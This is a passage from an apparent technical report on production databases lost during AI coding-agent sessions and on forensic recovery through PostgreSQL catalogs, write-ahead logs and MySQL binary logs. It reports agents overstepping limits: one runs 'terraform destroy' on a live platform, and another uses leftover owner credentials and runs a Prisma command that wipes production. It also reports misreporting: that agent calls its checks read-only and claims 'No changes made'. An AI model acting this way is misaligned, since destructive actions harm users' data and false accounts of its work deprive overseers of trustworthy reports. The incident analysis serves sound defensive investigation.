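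Railway restored the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes. Cooper counts those 30 minutes from when he and Crane connected, but PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days.

Reports conflict on how old the recovered data was, most likely because there were two restores. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup as a stopgap, and his first post, written before Railway's recovery, describes everything newer as gone. Abdelwahab, writing afterwards, says the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Crane also confirmed the recovery. But nobody has published a row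 count or said when the recovered copy was made, so data from the last hours before the deletion could be missing. Any bookings entered in the stopgap database over the weekend would also have needed merging into the recovered one.

It is not clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab mentions the offsite disaster backups, but also writes that the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. If Railway restored the customer's own backups, then the backups Crane thought he had lost were there all along. Either way, the copy survived a deletion made with a token that had full access to the account.

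Another Railway customer soon asked for the same help. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had run an SQL command that deleted a schema, a named group of tables, and everything in it. No one in the thread blames an agent. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked Railway to check its disaster backups. Railway replied that PocketOS had lost a volume, whereas this volume was intact, and that Railway could not roll back individual queries. This explains why Railway could not undo the command, but not whether an older offsite copy of the volume existed, which is what the customer had asked. docrocket-mad had copied the data directory before any restart and had begun a recovery from the write-ahead log.

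### DataTalks.Club: a snapshot only Amazon could see

Grigorev's loss began on the evening of 26 February 2026, while he was deploying a website with Claude Code from a new computer. Terraform, the tool he used to build and remove cloud resources, lists what it manages in a state file, which was still on his old computer. Terraform therefore treated the existing systems as missing and started to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

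While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across. He did not notice the agent unpack it and replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This sounded reasonable to Grigorev, so he let the agent run it. At about 11 p.m. the command removed the platform, including a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

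A backup should have run at 2 a.m. that day. Amazon's console showed no snapshots, but its event list, an environment record that the deletion had not removed, showed that the backup had taken place. Grigorev could not open the entry, and it did not prove that the snapshot still existed, but it gave him good reason to ask whether it did.

He paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his bill, and had an answer by about 12:30 a.m. Amazon's staff confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but they had found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. An internal team restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reports that Amazon's support helped recover the data.

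Grigorev then counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers and saw that the homework was back on the site. This is better evidence than anyone has published for PocketOS, though he gives no earlier count to compare it with. He also doesn't say when the snapshot was taken. If it was the 2 a.m. one, up to 21 hours of submissions would be missing.

Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, so they do not disappear with the database. Every night an automatic job also restores a fresh copy of the database and queries it, so he would learn of an unusable backup within a day.

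### The television edit: no usable backup

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. Its anonymous sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* was one of several articles that covered the story outside Sweden.

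The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed the loss but disputed the cause. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* lists TV4's statements in order. TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no "independently acting" agent was involved. Later, TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Priestley (2026) reported the denial on 19 October in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. Tom's Hardware's later article on Baude still lists the case among deletions by agents, qualified with "reportedly".

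Neither side has produced a server log. "The human factor" could describe an employee who gave an agent too much access, although TV4 explicitly ruled out AI, which counts against that reading. The case is therefore poor evidence about agents, but it is more useful as evidence about backups. Lindqvist herself said the main problem was the failure of Mastiff's backup, though nobody has explained how it failed.

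TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club rented their storage from companies that turned out to have another copy. According to Aftonbladet, Mastiff lost the edit from its own server, and the coverage mentions no outside company that might have had a second one. A copy might still have survived on the editors' computers, because editing programs often save projects there automatically. These projects are small, since they are mostly lists of cuts that refer to the raw footage. Producers also tend to send broadcasters review copies of finished episodes, which would at least show where the cuts were. TV4 has not said whether anyone searched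 for either, but the decision to start again from the raw footage suggests that nobody found a usable copy.

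## Telling a deleted row from a dropped table: what the database catalog shows

A query that returns zero rows doesn't show why, and where the rows might still be depends on the cause. After a DELETE, they stay in the table's file until vacuum clears them. After a TRUNCATE or a DROP, PostgreSQL removes the file, and the rows survive only in backups, logs or freed disk blocks. If someone has connected to the wrong database, nothing is missing. The catalog usually has enough information to distinguish these cases.

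### How a table becomes empty

The catalog table `pg_class` has one row for every table in the database. PostgreSQL's *pg_class* describes its columns. The two that matter most here are `oid`, an object identifier that stays with a table for as long as the table exists, and `relfilenode`, the name of the file on disk that holds the table's rows.

Moshayedi (2019) explains in *PostgreSQL Internals* that DELETE empties a table by going through it row by row and writing the current transaction's number into each row, which hides the row from later transactions. The table's object identifier and file number stay the same. TRUNCATE gives the table a new, empty file and schedules the old one for deletion when the transaction commits, without touching the rows. For a table with a million rows, Moshayedi puts DELETE at about 2.3 seconds and TRUNCATE at about 10 milliseconds, so a command that finished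 almost instantly may still have emptied a large table. In an example from interdb.jp's *Physical Structure of Database Cluster*, a table's object identifier and file number are both 18740 at first. After a TRUNCATE, the object identifier is the same but the file number is 18812.

DROP removes a table's catalog entry and its file. A CREATE with the same name then makes a different table with a new object identifier. People rarely type this pair of commands on a live system, but migration tools run them routinely. These tools run SQL files called migrations to keep a database's structure matched to an application's code. When such a tool resets a schema, it drops everything in the schema and may then recreate the tables without their rows.

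Before any of these checks, the investigator needs to rule out a wrong connection. Development and staging databases have the same table names as production and often hold few rows. The query `SELECT current_database(), inet_server_addr(), inet_server_port()` returns the database name, server address and port, which can be compared with the live application's settings. An investigator in the wrong database will also find unfamiliar object identifiers and could easily conclude that someone had recreated the tables.

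### Reading the signals

The table below assumes PostgreSQL 14 or later. The counters are for a database table that had 1,206 rows inserted and none removed before the incident.

| Signal | DELETE | TRUNCATE | DROP, then CREATE | Reset through Prisma's shadow database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object identifier (`oid`) | Same | Same | New | New |
| File identifier (`relfilenode`) | Same | New | New | New |
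| Row estimate (`reltuples`) | Old estimate, then 0 after a vacuum | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rows inserted and deleted (`pg_stat_user_tables`) | 1,206 and 1,206 | 1,206 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Migration ledger | Intact | Intact | Intact, unless someone dropped it too | Missing |
| Tables affected | The named table, and any whose foreign keys cascade | The named tables, and with CASCADE any that refer to them | The named tables | Every table in the schemas that were reset |

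One query lists most of the catalog signals:

```sql
SELECT relnamespace::regnamespace AS schema, relname,
       oid, relfilenode, reltuples, relacl
FROM pg_class WHERE relkind = 'r' ORDER BY oid;
```

It is best to run this before counting rows, because a count can clear away dead rows in the damaged table.

A changed object identifier is the clearest sign that a table was recreated, but detecting the change requires the old value. A backup in PostgreSQL's custom format includes it, and `pg_restore --list` prints it. Without such a backup, sorting the existing tables by identifier helps, because PostgreSQL assigns identifiers from a rising counter. Tables that a tool has just recreated normally appear together at the end, after tables that were created later than the originals.

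A changed file identifier is weaker evidence. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, CLUSTER, REINDEX and some forms of ALTER TABLE also change it, and none of these deletes rows. A DELETE followed by a VACUUM FULL leaves an empty table with a new file, just as a TRUNCATE does, but the counters and the row estimate differ. The estimate is 0 after the VACUUM FULL. After a TRUNCATE, it is −1 until someone vacuums or analyzes the table.

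The row estimate, `reltuples`, is the easiest signal to misread. TRUNCATE resets it to −1, even if PostgreSQL has vacuumed the table for years, but according to PostgreSQL's manual the value is −1 if the table "has never yet been vacuumed or analyzed". *Redefine pg_class.reltuples to be -1 before the first VACUUM or ANALYZE* (Lane, 2020) introduced the value to separate tables of unknown size from tables that a vacuum had found empty. The change sets −1 both in the code that creates a table and in `RelationSetNewRelfilenode`, the function that TRUNCATE calls in Moshayedi's walkthrough.

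The estimate can mislead in other ways. Vacuuming the empty table changes the value from −1 to 0, which is also the value after a DELETE and a vacuum. A small table may have had −1 all along, because autovacuum ignores a new table until it has had more than about 50 changes. Pryzby reported in *pg15* that on PostgreSQL 15 a vacuum could leave the value at −1 after an upgrade. Before PostgreSQL 14, new and truncated tables had a value of 0.

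The counters in `pg_stat_user_tables` can distinguish a TRUNCATE from a DROP without any earlier record. After a TRUNCATE, PostgreSQL sets the counts of live and dead rows to zero but keeps the lifetime totals of inserts and deletes, as its source file *pgstat_relation.c* shows. After a DROP, it discards all the table's statistics. An empty table with thousands of past inserts and almost no deletes was therefore probably truncated.

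These totals include changes that a transaction later rolled back, so a high delete count can come from a mass deletion that never took effect. They can also restart for unrelated reasons, because an administrator can reset them with `pg_stat_reset()` and PostgreSQL discards them after a crash. If undamaged tables in the same database still have large totals, nobody has reset the counters for the whole database, although someone could have reset them for a single table.

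The permissions in the `relacl` column are another clue. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* recommends a read-only role for agents, with a grant on all tables in a schema. That grant doesn't cover tables created later, so the role can still read a table emptied by DELETE or TRUNCATE, but normally gets "permission denied" on one that was dropped and recreated.

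### How a comparison command can erase a live database

Prisma is a library that connects applications to databases, and it includes a migration tool. Its `migrate diff` command compares two versions of a database's structure. If one of them is given as a folder of migrations, Prisma version 7 and earlier runs those migrations in a scratch database, called the shadow database, to determine the structure they produce.

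Normally Prisma creates a shadow database and deletes it afterwards. Some hosting providers don't allow this, so the user can supply the address of an existing database instead. Based on Prisma's *About the shadow database*, the command then proceeds as follows:

1. It resets the database at that address.
2. It runs the project's migrations there, from the oldest to the newest.
3. It reads the resulting structure.
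4. It compares that structure with the other version named in the command.

If the address belongs to the production database, the first step deletes the live data and the second creates new, empty tables. Madden (2026) writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on Prisma's blog, that every run starts with this wipe, without a prompt. The documentation warns users not to give the main and shadow databases the same address, because that "might delete all the data in your database".

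Madden argues that such losses are failures of the tool more than of the agent. Prisma has an interest in saying so, because the article promotes Prisma 8, which has no shadow database and plans migrations without connecting to one. But the danger is hard to see from the command because, as Wisp points out, "diff" suggests a comparison, which should not change anything.

### The Wisp investigation

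In July 2026, Wisp, which sells a system for managing blogs, published *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, an account of how it traced the loss of its own production data. The first sign was that a returning user got a new account. Wisp searched the application logs for a mass DELETE and looked through recent deployments, but found nothing in either.

The team turned to the database. The `User` table held three rows, all newer than the suspected time of the incident, from people who had logged back in without realising that their data was gone. Wisp then relied on four observations:

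- The table `_prisma_migrations` no longer existed. This is Prisma's ledger, the list of migrations that it has applied.
- Every important table had a `reltuples` value of −1.
- The counters showed almost no deleted rows.
- Every schema that Prisma managed was empty, but a schema belonging to a separate agent framework still had months of data.

Wisp concluded that a Prisma command had dropped and recreated the tables. It ruled out its automated deployment pipeline because the pipeline could run only `prisma migrate deploy` and `prisma migrate status`, and a successful deployment would have left a ledger with entries.

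A search of the code and its working copies found a discarded copy on a developer's machine. Its `.env` file, where projects keep settings and passwords, contained credentials with owner-level access to production. Someone had left the file there after an earlier debugging session. Claude Code, a coding agent, had worked in that folder and picked up the credentials.

Claude Code saves each session to a file on the user's machine, and this machine had nearly 2,000 of them. In one, Wisp found the command:

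`npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"`

The agent had named production as both the database to inspect and the scratch database. Just before running the command, it wrote "Read-only checks only". Afterwards it reported, "Prod is completely healthy. No changes made: all read-only."

The second statement may have been a reasonable reading of the command's output, which Wisp doesn't reproduce. If Prisma read the live structure after rebuilding it, it compared the database with itself and could not have found a difference. Even if Prisma read the structure before the rebuild, production may well have matched its migrations. The comparison covered only tables and columns, like the Drizzle check in the Replit case, so it would not have revealed the missing rows.

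### How much Wisp's evidence proves

A TRUNCATE also produces −1 values, so Wisp is wrong to call them unambiguous evidence that the tables were new. A TRUNCATE adds nothing to the delete counts, so the −1 values and low delete counts together don't rule out that someone truncated every table.

The missing ledger counts against that explanation, because TRUNCATE never removes a table. Wisp's deployments used `migrate deploy`, so a ledger had almost certainly existed. However, Wisp searched `information_schema.tables`, which lists only tables that the current user has some right to use, so a restricted user might not see a ledger that still exists. An investigator should therefore look for it as the database's owner, or in `pg_class`.

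The missing ledger proves only that someone dropped that one table. Wisp had already run a query that returned both insert and delete counts, but it reports only the deletes. The insert counts could have shown whether the other tables were new or truncated. For the `User` table, an insert count of about three would mean a new table, and a count in the thousands would mean a truncated one.

The surviving schema rules out DROP DATABASE, which would have removed every schema, but it doesn't support Wisp's further claim that only a Prisma command could have left it in place. Any script that dropped the same schemas and ran the same migrations would have left the same pattern. The catalog also doesn't show which Prisma command ran, because `prisma db push --force-reset` also drops and recreates the tables and leaves no ledger.

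The same mistake can have a different result. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi), a Railway customer describes passing a production address to the same option of `migrate diff`. The database had 66 applied migrations before the command and no tables in its public schema afterwards, so either the rebuilding step failed or Prisma dropped the tables it had rebuilt. An investigator who expected Wisp's pattern of empty but recreated tables would have looked for a different cause.

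Identifying the command therefore depends largely on the session file. A program running as the developer can change this file, since it is an ordinary file on the developer's machine, although Wisp calls it immutable. Wisp also found the file partly by luck. Its published search pattern includes `db push`, `migrate reset`, `migrate dev` and `--accept-data-loss`, but nothing that matches `prisma migrate diff`, so the file must have matched because of other text in the session. Adding `migrate diff` and `shadow-database-url` would let anyone who reuses the pattern search for this command directly.

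The timing is good evidence for Wisp's conclusion, provided that the clocks on the developer's machine and the server agreed. The session file records the command at 14:32:39 UTC, and the first new user row has a creation time of 14:33:51, 72 seconds later. If people signed in about once an hour, there would be only about a 2% chance of a sign-in within 72 seconds of an unrelated command. Wisp goes too far in saying that the timing made a likely explanation certain. The new row shows only that the wipe happened before 14:33:51, and at one sign-in an hour, the first new account could have appeared long after the wipe.

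A record of the last successful visit by an existing user would set the earliest possible time. The catalog has more direct evidence, because each row of `pg_class` has a hidden `xmin` column containing the ID of the transaction that wrote it. The write-ahead log, if it survives, shows when that transaction committed.

Despite these gaps, Wisp's explanation is very probably right. The command would have produced all four observations, the agent had the credentials to run it, and the times fit.

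### An agent that reported the damage itself

Later the same month, another developer lost a database to the same command and got a very different account from the agent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to 28 July. The developer had given Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, direct access to a personal website's live database, hosted on Supabase, a PostgreSQL provider. Within about ten minutes, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database as the shadow database.

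According to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the agent next wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed, that it was to blame and that it had to say so immediately.

The reset affected 22 tables, which had held almost 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the site's users, reviews and likes. According to the AI Incident Database, Prisma dropped all 22 tables, while Madden writes that every table turned up empty. Antipov's explanation largely reconciles the two accounts. Prisma dropped the tables, then rebuilt the database from an outdated migrations folder. Most tables came back empty, but `BlogPost` and `ApiKey` were missing because the old migrations did not include them.

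The two missing tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, help identify which command ran. `prisma db push` builds tables from the project's current schema file, so it would have recreated both if that file described them. If the database's structure matches an old migrations folder, the migrations were probably replayed instead. Wisp could have made the same comparison if its own folder was out of date.

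The two agents gave opposite accounts of the same kind of event, but what an agent reports doesn't affect what PostgreSQL writes to its catalog. In both databases, the rebuilt tables would have new object identifiers and new files. The Opus 5 agent's warning still helped, because the developer knew at once that something was wrong, whereas Wisp learned of its loss from a user and had to search thousands of files for the cause. But "destroyed" was a rough description that didn't specify which tables were empty and which were missing, or that backups and other sources still held most of the content.

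## Reading the write-ahead log: what was changed, when and by which transaction

PostgreSQL's write-ahead log has a record for every row that a DELETE removed and a timestamp for every commit. The catalog can show how someone emptied a table, but it seldom shows when, and it doesn't list the deleted rows. An investigator who still has the log files can usually count the deleted rows, date the deletion and find the transaction's ID, but needs other records to connect that transaction to an agent.

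### How PostgreSQL organises the log

PostgreSQL's *WAL Internals* defines the log sequence number (LSN) of a record as a byte offset into the log. LSNs only increase, so a record with a higher LSN came later, and the difference between two LSNs is the number of bytes of log between them.

The LSN also determines the name of the 16 MB file, called a segment, that contains the record. *WAL, LSN and File Names* (fluca1978, 2020) shows a server at LSN C/CE7BAD70 writing to the file 000000010000000C000000CE. The first eight digits are the timeline, a number that goes up when someone restores the database to an earlier point or promotes a replica. The next eight hold the part of the LSN before the slash (C), and the last eight hold the first two digits after it (CE). The remaining digits of the LSN (7BAD70) give the position inside the file, about halfway through.

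Each record has an LSN, a type, the number of the transaction that wrote it and, for changes to tables, the file and page it changed. PostgreSQL doesn't record the time of each row change. It records only the time the transaction ends, in a COMMIT or ABORT record, using the server's clock. If an agent deleted rows at 09:40 but left the transaction open until 10:15, the only time recorded for the deletion is 10:15. If the log is complete and contains no COMMIT record for the transaction, the deletion never took effect.

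Some records also include a copy of a whole page. PostgreSQL periodically makes a checkpoint by writing all changed pages to the data files, so that crash recovery can start from there. The first time a page changes after a checkpoint, PostgreSQL saves the entire page in the log, in case a power cut leaves the page half-written on disk. These full-page images can contain deleted rows.

If an administrator has set up archiving, PostgreSQL copies each WAL segment to the archive when it moves on to the next, as interdb.jp's *Continuous Archiving and Archive Logs* describes. The current segment is not in the archive yet, and on a server with few writes it may contain the deletion. Calling `pg_switch_wal()` closes that segment early so that PostgreSQL archives it.

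When PostgreSQL recycles a segment, it renames the file for future use, and the old records stay inside until new ones overwrite them. A segment that seems to have disappeared from `pg_wal` may therefore still be there under a later name. An expert can work out the original name from the page headers and give it to a copy of the file.

Two tools list the records. `pg_waldump` is a command-line program that reads segment files directly. PostgreSQL's *pg_waldump* warns that the program can give wrong results while the server is running and reads only the chosen timeline. It is therefore best to run it on copied files, and anyone who has already restored the database needs to check which timeline contains the damage. The `pg_walinspect` extension, available from version 15, provides similar information through SQL queries on a running server. By default, only superusers and members of one privileged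 role can use it. Customers of a hosting provider may have to ask the provider to run either tool.

### What DELETE, TRUNCATE and DROP look like

In *UNDELETE data FROM table*, Berg (2024) deleted one row from a small address book and looked up the deletion in the log. The log record showed that transaction 2844 had deleted item 4 on page 0 of a particular table file. PostgreSQL's *xl_heap_delete Struct Reference* lists the record's four fields: the deleting transaction, the row's position on the page and two sets of flags. These fields total eight bytes and don't include the deleted name or address.

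An INSERT record contains the whole new row. An UPDATE record contains the new version, sometimes without a beginning or end that it shares with the old one. PostgreSQL can therefore use the log to repeat changes on an older copy, but cannot use it to undo them. *Transaction Log Based Application Error Recovery and Point In-Time Query* (2012) describes a database design that adds old contents to several kinds of log record, so the server can return any page to an earlier moment within the retention window. The paper reports no noticeable loss of speed from the extra logging.

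TRUNCATE and DROP write no records for individual rows of the table. A TRUNCATE appears as a new, empty file, a change to the table's entry in `pg_class`, and a COMMIT record that lists the old file for removal. A DROP appears as DELETE records for rows in the catalog tables, followed by a COMMIT record that lists the table's file. Someone who only counts DELETE records could mistake the removal of a 40-column table for the deletion of a few dozen rows. The file number in each DELETE record shows which kind of table the row came from, because catalog tables normally have numbers below 16384 and users' tables have higher ones.

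Record names in the output can also be misleading. A record labelled "Storage" and "TRUNCATE" usually comes from vacuum trimming empty pages off the end of a file, rather than from the TRUNCATE command. PostgreSQL has a separate record for the command, with flags for options such as CASCADE, but writes it only if the server is configured to support logical decoding, described below.

Filtering by transaction can also hide evidence. *使用 pg_waldump 和 pg_walinspect 查看 WAL 文件的内容*, a Chinese guide to the two tools, shows output in which the record that creates a new file has the transaction number 0, so a filter on the transaction's number would miss it. For a recreated table, the investigator can take the transaction number from the `xmin` column of `pg_class`, find that transaction's COMMIT record, and read all the records just before it without a filter.

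### Finding who deleted 12,000 orders

Suppose a shop's `orders` table has 50,000 rows when a full backup runs at 02:00. The table doesn't change until 10:15:07, when transaction 81204 commits the deletion of 12,000 rows. Customers then add 310 orders and make one change to each of 45 surviving orders before the owner notices the loss and stops all writes at 11:00.

The live table now has 38,310 rows, 11,690 fewer than the backup. This difference understates the loss because the new orders offset some of the missing rows.

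The deleted rows are probably gone from the table's file as well, because 12,000 dead rows are enough to trigger autovacuum on a table of this size. Until it ran, an administrator could have read the dead rows with the `pg_dirtyread` extension, which Berg demonstrates in *PostgreSQL and Undelete*.

The investigator copies the log segments to a separate machine and looks up the table's file with `SELECT pg_relation_filepath('orders')`. In this example the answer is `base/16384/16402`, meaning file 16402 in database 16384. The default tablespace (storage area) has the number 1663. Two commands then count the changes by type and the deletions by transaction:

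```sh
pg_waldump -p /evidence/pg_wal -R 1663/16384/16402 --stats=record \
  000000010000000300000051 00000001000000030000005C

pg_waldump -p /evidence/pg_wal -R 1663/16384/16402 \
  000000010000000300000051 00000001000000030000005C |
  grep 'desc: DELETE' | grep -o 'tx: *[0-9]*' | sort | uniq -c
```

Apart from the records that vacuum wrote, the first command finds these changes:

| Record type | Records |
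|---|---|
| DELETE | 12,000 |
| INSERT | 310 |
| UPDATE and HOT_UPDATE | 45 |

PostgreSQL logs an update as HOT_UPDATE when the new row version fits on the same page and needs no new index entries. The figures match the live table, since 50,000 − 12,000 + 310 = 38,310. A different total would suggest a missing segment, a bulk load (which has its own record type), or rolled-back changes.

The second command attributes all 12,000 deletions to transaction 81204. The COMMIT record does not appear in either result, because it refers to no table and the `-R` option filters it out. The investigator therefore searches again with `-x 81204` in place of `-R`. Shortened, the output looks like this:

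```text
tx: 81204, lsn: 3/5A012038, DELETE off: 1,  rel 1663/16384/16402 blk 96 FPW
tx: 81204, lsn: 3/5A0142F8, DELETE off: 15, rel 1663/16384/16402 blk 96
...
tx: 81204, lsn: 3/5A1F07C8, COMMIT 2026-10-05 10:15:07.412086 UTC
```

This search covers every table, so it would also show any items from those orders that the transaction had deleted. In the example, it shows no other changes.

Several details can cause an investigator to misread the log. If an agent's first attempt fails and it tries again, the log contains DELETE records from both attempts, but only those in the committed transaction took effect. If the client used savepoints, parts of the transaction may have their own transaction IDs, which the COMMIT record lists. `pg_waldump` prints times in the time zone of the machine it runs on, so an investigator in Stockholm would see 12:15:07 for the same commit.

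The investigator can identify the deleted orders from the page and position in each log record. On a server restored from the 02:00 backup, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE ctid = '(96,15)'` returns the order that occupied item 15 on page 96. This works because the backup is a copy of the data files and nobody changed the table between the backup and the deletion. Loading an SQL export would put the rows in new positions.

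### What the log leaves out

The log would contain the same 12,000 records whether an agent ran one DELETE with a badly written condition or a script that deleted the orders one by one within a single transaction. PostgreSQL's *pg_walinspect* has no output columns for the SQL text, database role or client. Other records can supply these details, but usually only if someone enabled those records beforehand.

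| Missing from the log | Where to look | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| SQL text | Statement log or pgAudit | `log_statement` set to `mod` or `all`, or pgAudit installed and configured |
| Database role | Prefix of each line in the server log | A prefix that includes the user name |
| Client address | Connection log | `log_connections` switched on |
| Deleted values | Logical decoding | A suitable log level and replica identity, explained below |
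| Deleted values | Full-page images | `full_page_writes` left on, as it is by default |

PostgreSQL does not log ordinary statements by default. The pgAudit extension records more than the built-in statement log, including the tables involved and the statements that run inside a function. It can also record the number of affected rows, which would make a statement that affected 12,000 rows easy to find.

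Transaction 81204 can be hard to match to a statement in the server log. Administrators can add the transaction number to each line of the log, but PostgreSQL normally logs a statement before running it and assigns the number only when the transaction first changes something. The line for the DELETE may therefore show 0, and the investigator then has to match the statement by time and table. If the log has a DELETE on `orders` at 10:15:06 and no other around that time, the match is strong but still indirect.

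Even without a statement log, the SQL text may survive in `pg_stat_statements`, an extension that some hosting providers enable for performance monitoring. It keeps the text of each kind of query with the role that ran it, the number of calls and the total number of rows. It replaces values with placeholders, so the investigator might learn that the condition compared a date but not which date.

Many applications also use a connection pool, a set of open database connections that requests borrow in turn. The role and client address are then the same for every request, and the connection may date from days before the deletion. *Ancora* (2025), a system for repairing web applications after an attack, deals with this by tracing operating-system calls, which show when a request held a connection and which database process served it. Everything that process did in the interval belongs to that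 request. *Ancora* then takes the SQL text from what the database wrote to its statement log. An owner could trace an agent's requests this way, but only if the tracing was running before the damage.

Logical decoding is a PostgreSQL feature that turns log records into readable row changes, usually to copy them to another system. If the server was already logging for logical decoding when a row was deleted, the table's replica identity setting determines what the DELETE record includes about the old row. By default, the record includes the primary key, which identifies the row. In the example, that would give a list of 12,000 order numbers. With the setting `FULL`, the record includes the entire old row. Changing the setting after the deletion does not add anything to old records.

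Full-page images often fill this gap without any preparation. A page image saved with the deletion still contains the dead row. The record in Berg's example included a 136-byte image, which matches the combined size of the page header and both address-book rows, including the deleted one.

In the shop, nobody had changed the old orders since 02:00, and by default PostgreSQL makes a checkpoint at least every five minutes while there is activity. The log record for the first deletion on each page would therefore normally include an image of that page, marked FPW in the output above. If a page holds about 75 orders and the deleted ones were stored next to each other, around 160 images would contain all of them. `pg_waldump` can save the images as files with `--save-fullpage`, and PostgreSQL's `pageinspect` extension can list the rows in them. Very long values need a separate search, because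 PostgreSQL stores them in another table.

After a mass deletion of old rows, the log often contains the deleted values, although an agent that reads about the eight-byte record could reasonably conclude otherwise.

### MySQL and SQLite

MySQL's default storage engine, InnoDB, has a redo log for crash recovery, and the server has a separate binary log, mainly to copy changes to replicas. In the default row-based format, the binary log contains a before-image of each deleted row, with the values of all its columns.

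With these before-images, someone can reverse a deletion directly by reading the transaction's changes from last to first, turning each deletion into an insertion and swapping the old and new values of each update. MariaDB, a database derived from MySQL, has a `--flashback` option that does this, and open-source tools do it for MySQL. In the shop's case, this would produce 12,000 INSERT statements that don't affect the 310 new orders or the 45 changed ones.

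The method fails for TRUNCATE and DROP, because MySQL logs these as commands without any rows. It also needs the full before-image, which MySQL logs by default. With the `MINIMAL` setting, the log records only the primary key of a deleted row. For most of MySQL's history, the binary log also omitted rows that InnoDB deleted because of a cascading foreign key, so the log could show that an order was deleted but not its items. Administrators can also delete binary log files. These are numbered consecutively, so a gap in the middle of the sequence is a reason to ask who removed the missing file.

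If the logs are incomplete, the running server's memory may still show who was connected. *MemTraceDB* (Nissan, 2025) extracted user names, client addresses, client programs and query text from copies of the MySQL process's memory. In the experiments, the memory held about 9,997 queries, which covers less than two minutes at 100 queries a second. A memory copy is therefore worth making only if someone can do it almost immediately and before a restart. The tool looks for data at fixed offsets that Nissan measured by experiment, and these may differ in other MySQL versions.

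SQLite stores a whole database in one file. In WAL mode, it writes new versions of changed pages to a second file whose name ends in `-wal`. This file has no timestamps and no transaction numbers like PostgreSQL's, so it can show which pages changed but not when.

By default, SQLite runs a checkpoint when the log reaches about 1,000 pages. It copies the new pages into the main file and can then overwrite the log from the beginning. When the last program closes the database, SQLite normally runs a final checkpoint and deletes the log file, so an investigator can destroy the evidence by opening the database and closing it again.

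It is important to copy the main file, the `-wal` file and the `-shm` file together before opening anything. If no checkpoint has run since the deletion, the main file still contains the old pages, so a second copy of it, opened without the log, would show the deleted rows.

### How much researchers have recovered

Forensic researchers have tested what they can recover from logs and raw pages when the database's own tools are not enough. In *Forensic analysis of SQL server transaction log in unallocated area*, Choi and Lee (2023) worked out the format of the log in Microsoft's SQL Server, where a deletion record contains the whole deleted row. In a test, they inserted 3,000 rows, updated 1,000 and deleted 1,000. Their program and two commercial tools each identified all 5,000 records in the intact log.

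The researchers then deleted log backups from a test volume and searched the freed disk space for byte patterns typical of log records. They rebuilt 974 of 1,000 insertions from one deleted file and 967 of 1,000 from another. The deleted files contained only insertions, so the test did not measure a recovery rate for deletion records.

The results were much worse on a real server that had been in use for about eight years. The program found 37 million places in 1.18 TB of free space that looked like log records. From a sample of 50,000, Choi and Lee could analyse 2,587 and rebuild 27. They attribute the low yield to the variety of data that had accumulated on the disk. Fragmentation can also split a record across distant blocks. Some of the rebuilt records were from 2020, on a server used until 2022, so log data can survive for a long time. But an owner trying to recover a particular 12,000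 rows this way from a busy disk would probably recover few of them.

In *InnoDB Database Forensics*, Frühwirt, Kieseberg and colleagues rebuilt MySQL commands from the redo log instead of the binary log. In a small table, they recovered a value that an update had overwritten, but only the primary key of a deleted row. They demonstrated a prototype on example records and reported no error rates. The default redo log they examined consisted of two five-megabyte files, which InnoDB overwrote in turn, so it covered only a short period on a busy server.

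Other researchers read the data pages instead of the log, a method Wagner, Rasin and Grier (2016) call database carving. Their tool, described in *Database Image Content Explorer*, rebuilds rows, including deleted ones, from a disk or memory image without a working database.

Wagner, Rasin and colleagues (2017), in *Carving database storage to detect and trace security breaches*, measured how long a deleted row lasted in an Oracle table of about 9,000 rows. After deleting the row, they ran batches of 10 deletions and 20 insertions. The tool could still recover the row after two batches. By the end of the third, a new row had overwritten it, but the table's indexes still contained two of its three values. This was one row in one test, and PostgreSQL and Oracle reuse space differently, but the result is a good reason to search indexes before giving up on an overwritten row.

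Wagner and colleagues also compare the recovered rows with a log of SQL commands to find commands missing from the log. In their example, they recover the deleted rows of three customers: Christine in Chicago, Christopher in Seattle and Thomas in Austin. The log has two DELETE commands, one for customers in Chicago and one for names beginning with "Chris". Neither would have deleted Thomas's row, so at least one command is missing from the log.

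The same comparison works with an agent's transcript in place of the log. A deleted row that matches none of the transcript's DELETE commands suggests that a script, another session or another user deleted it. A match is weaker evidence that a particular command deleted the row. In the example, both commands match Christine's row, so the row alone cannot show which one deleted it.

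## Restoring a database to the moment before the damage

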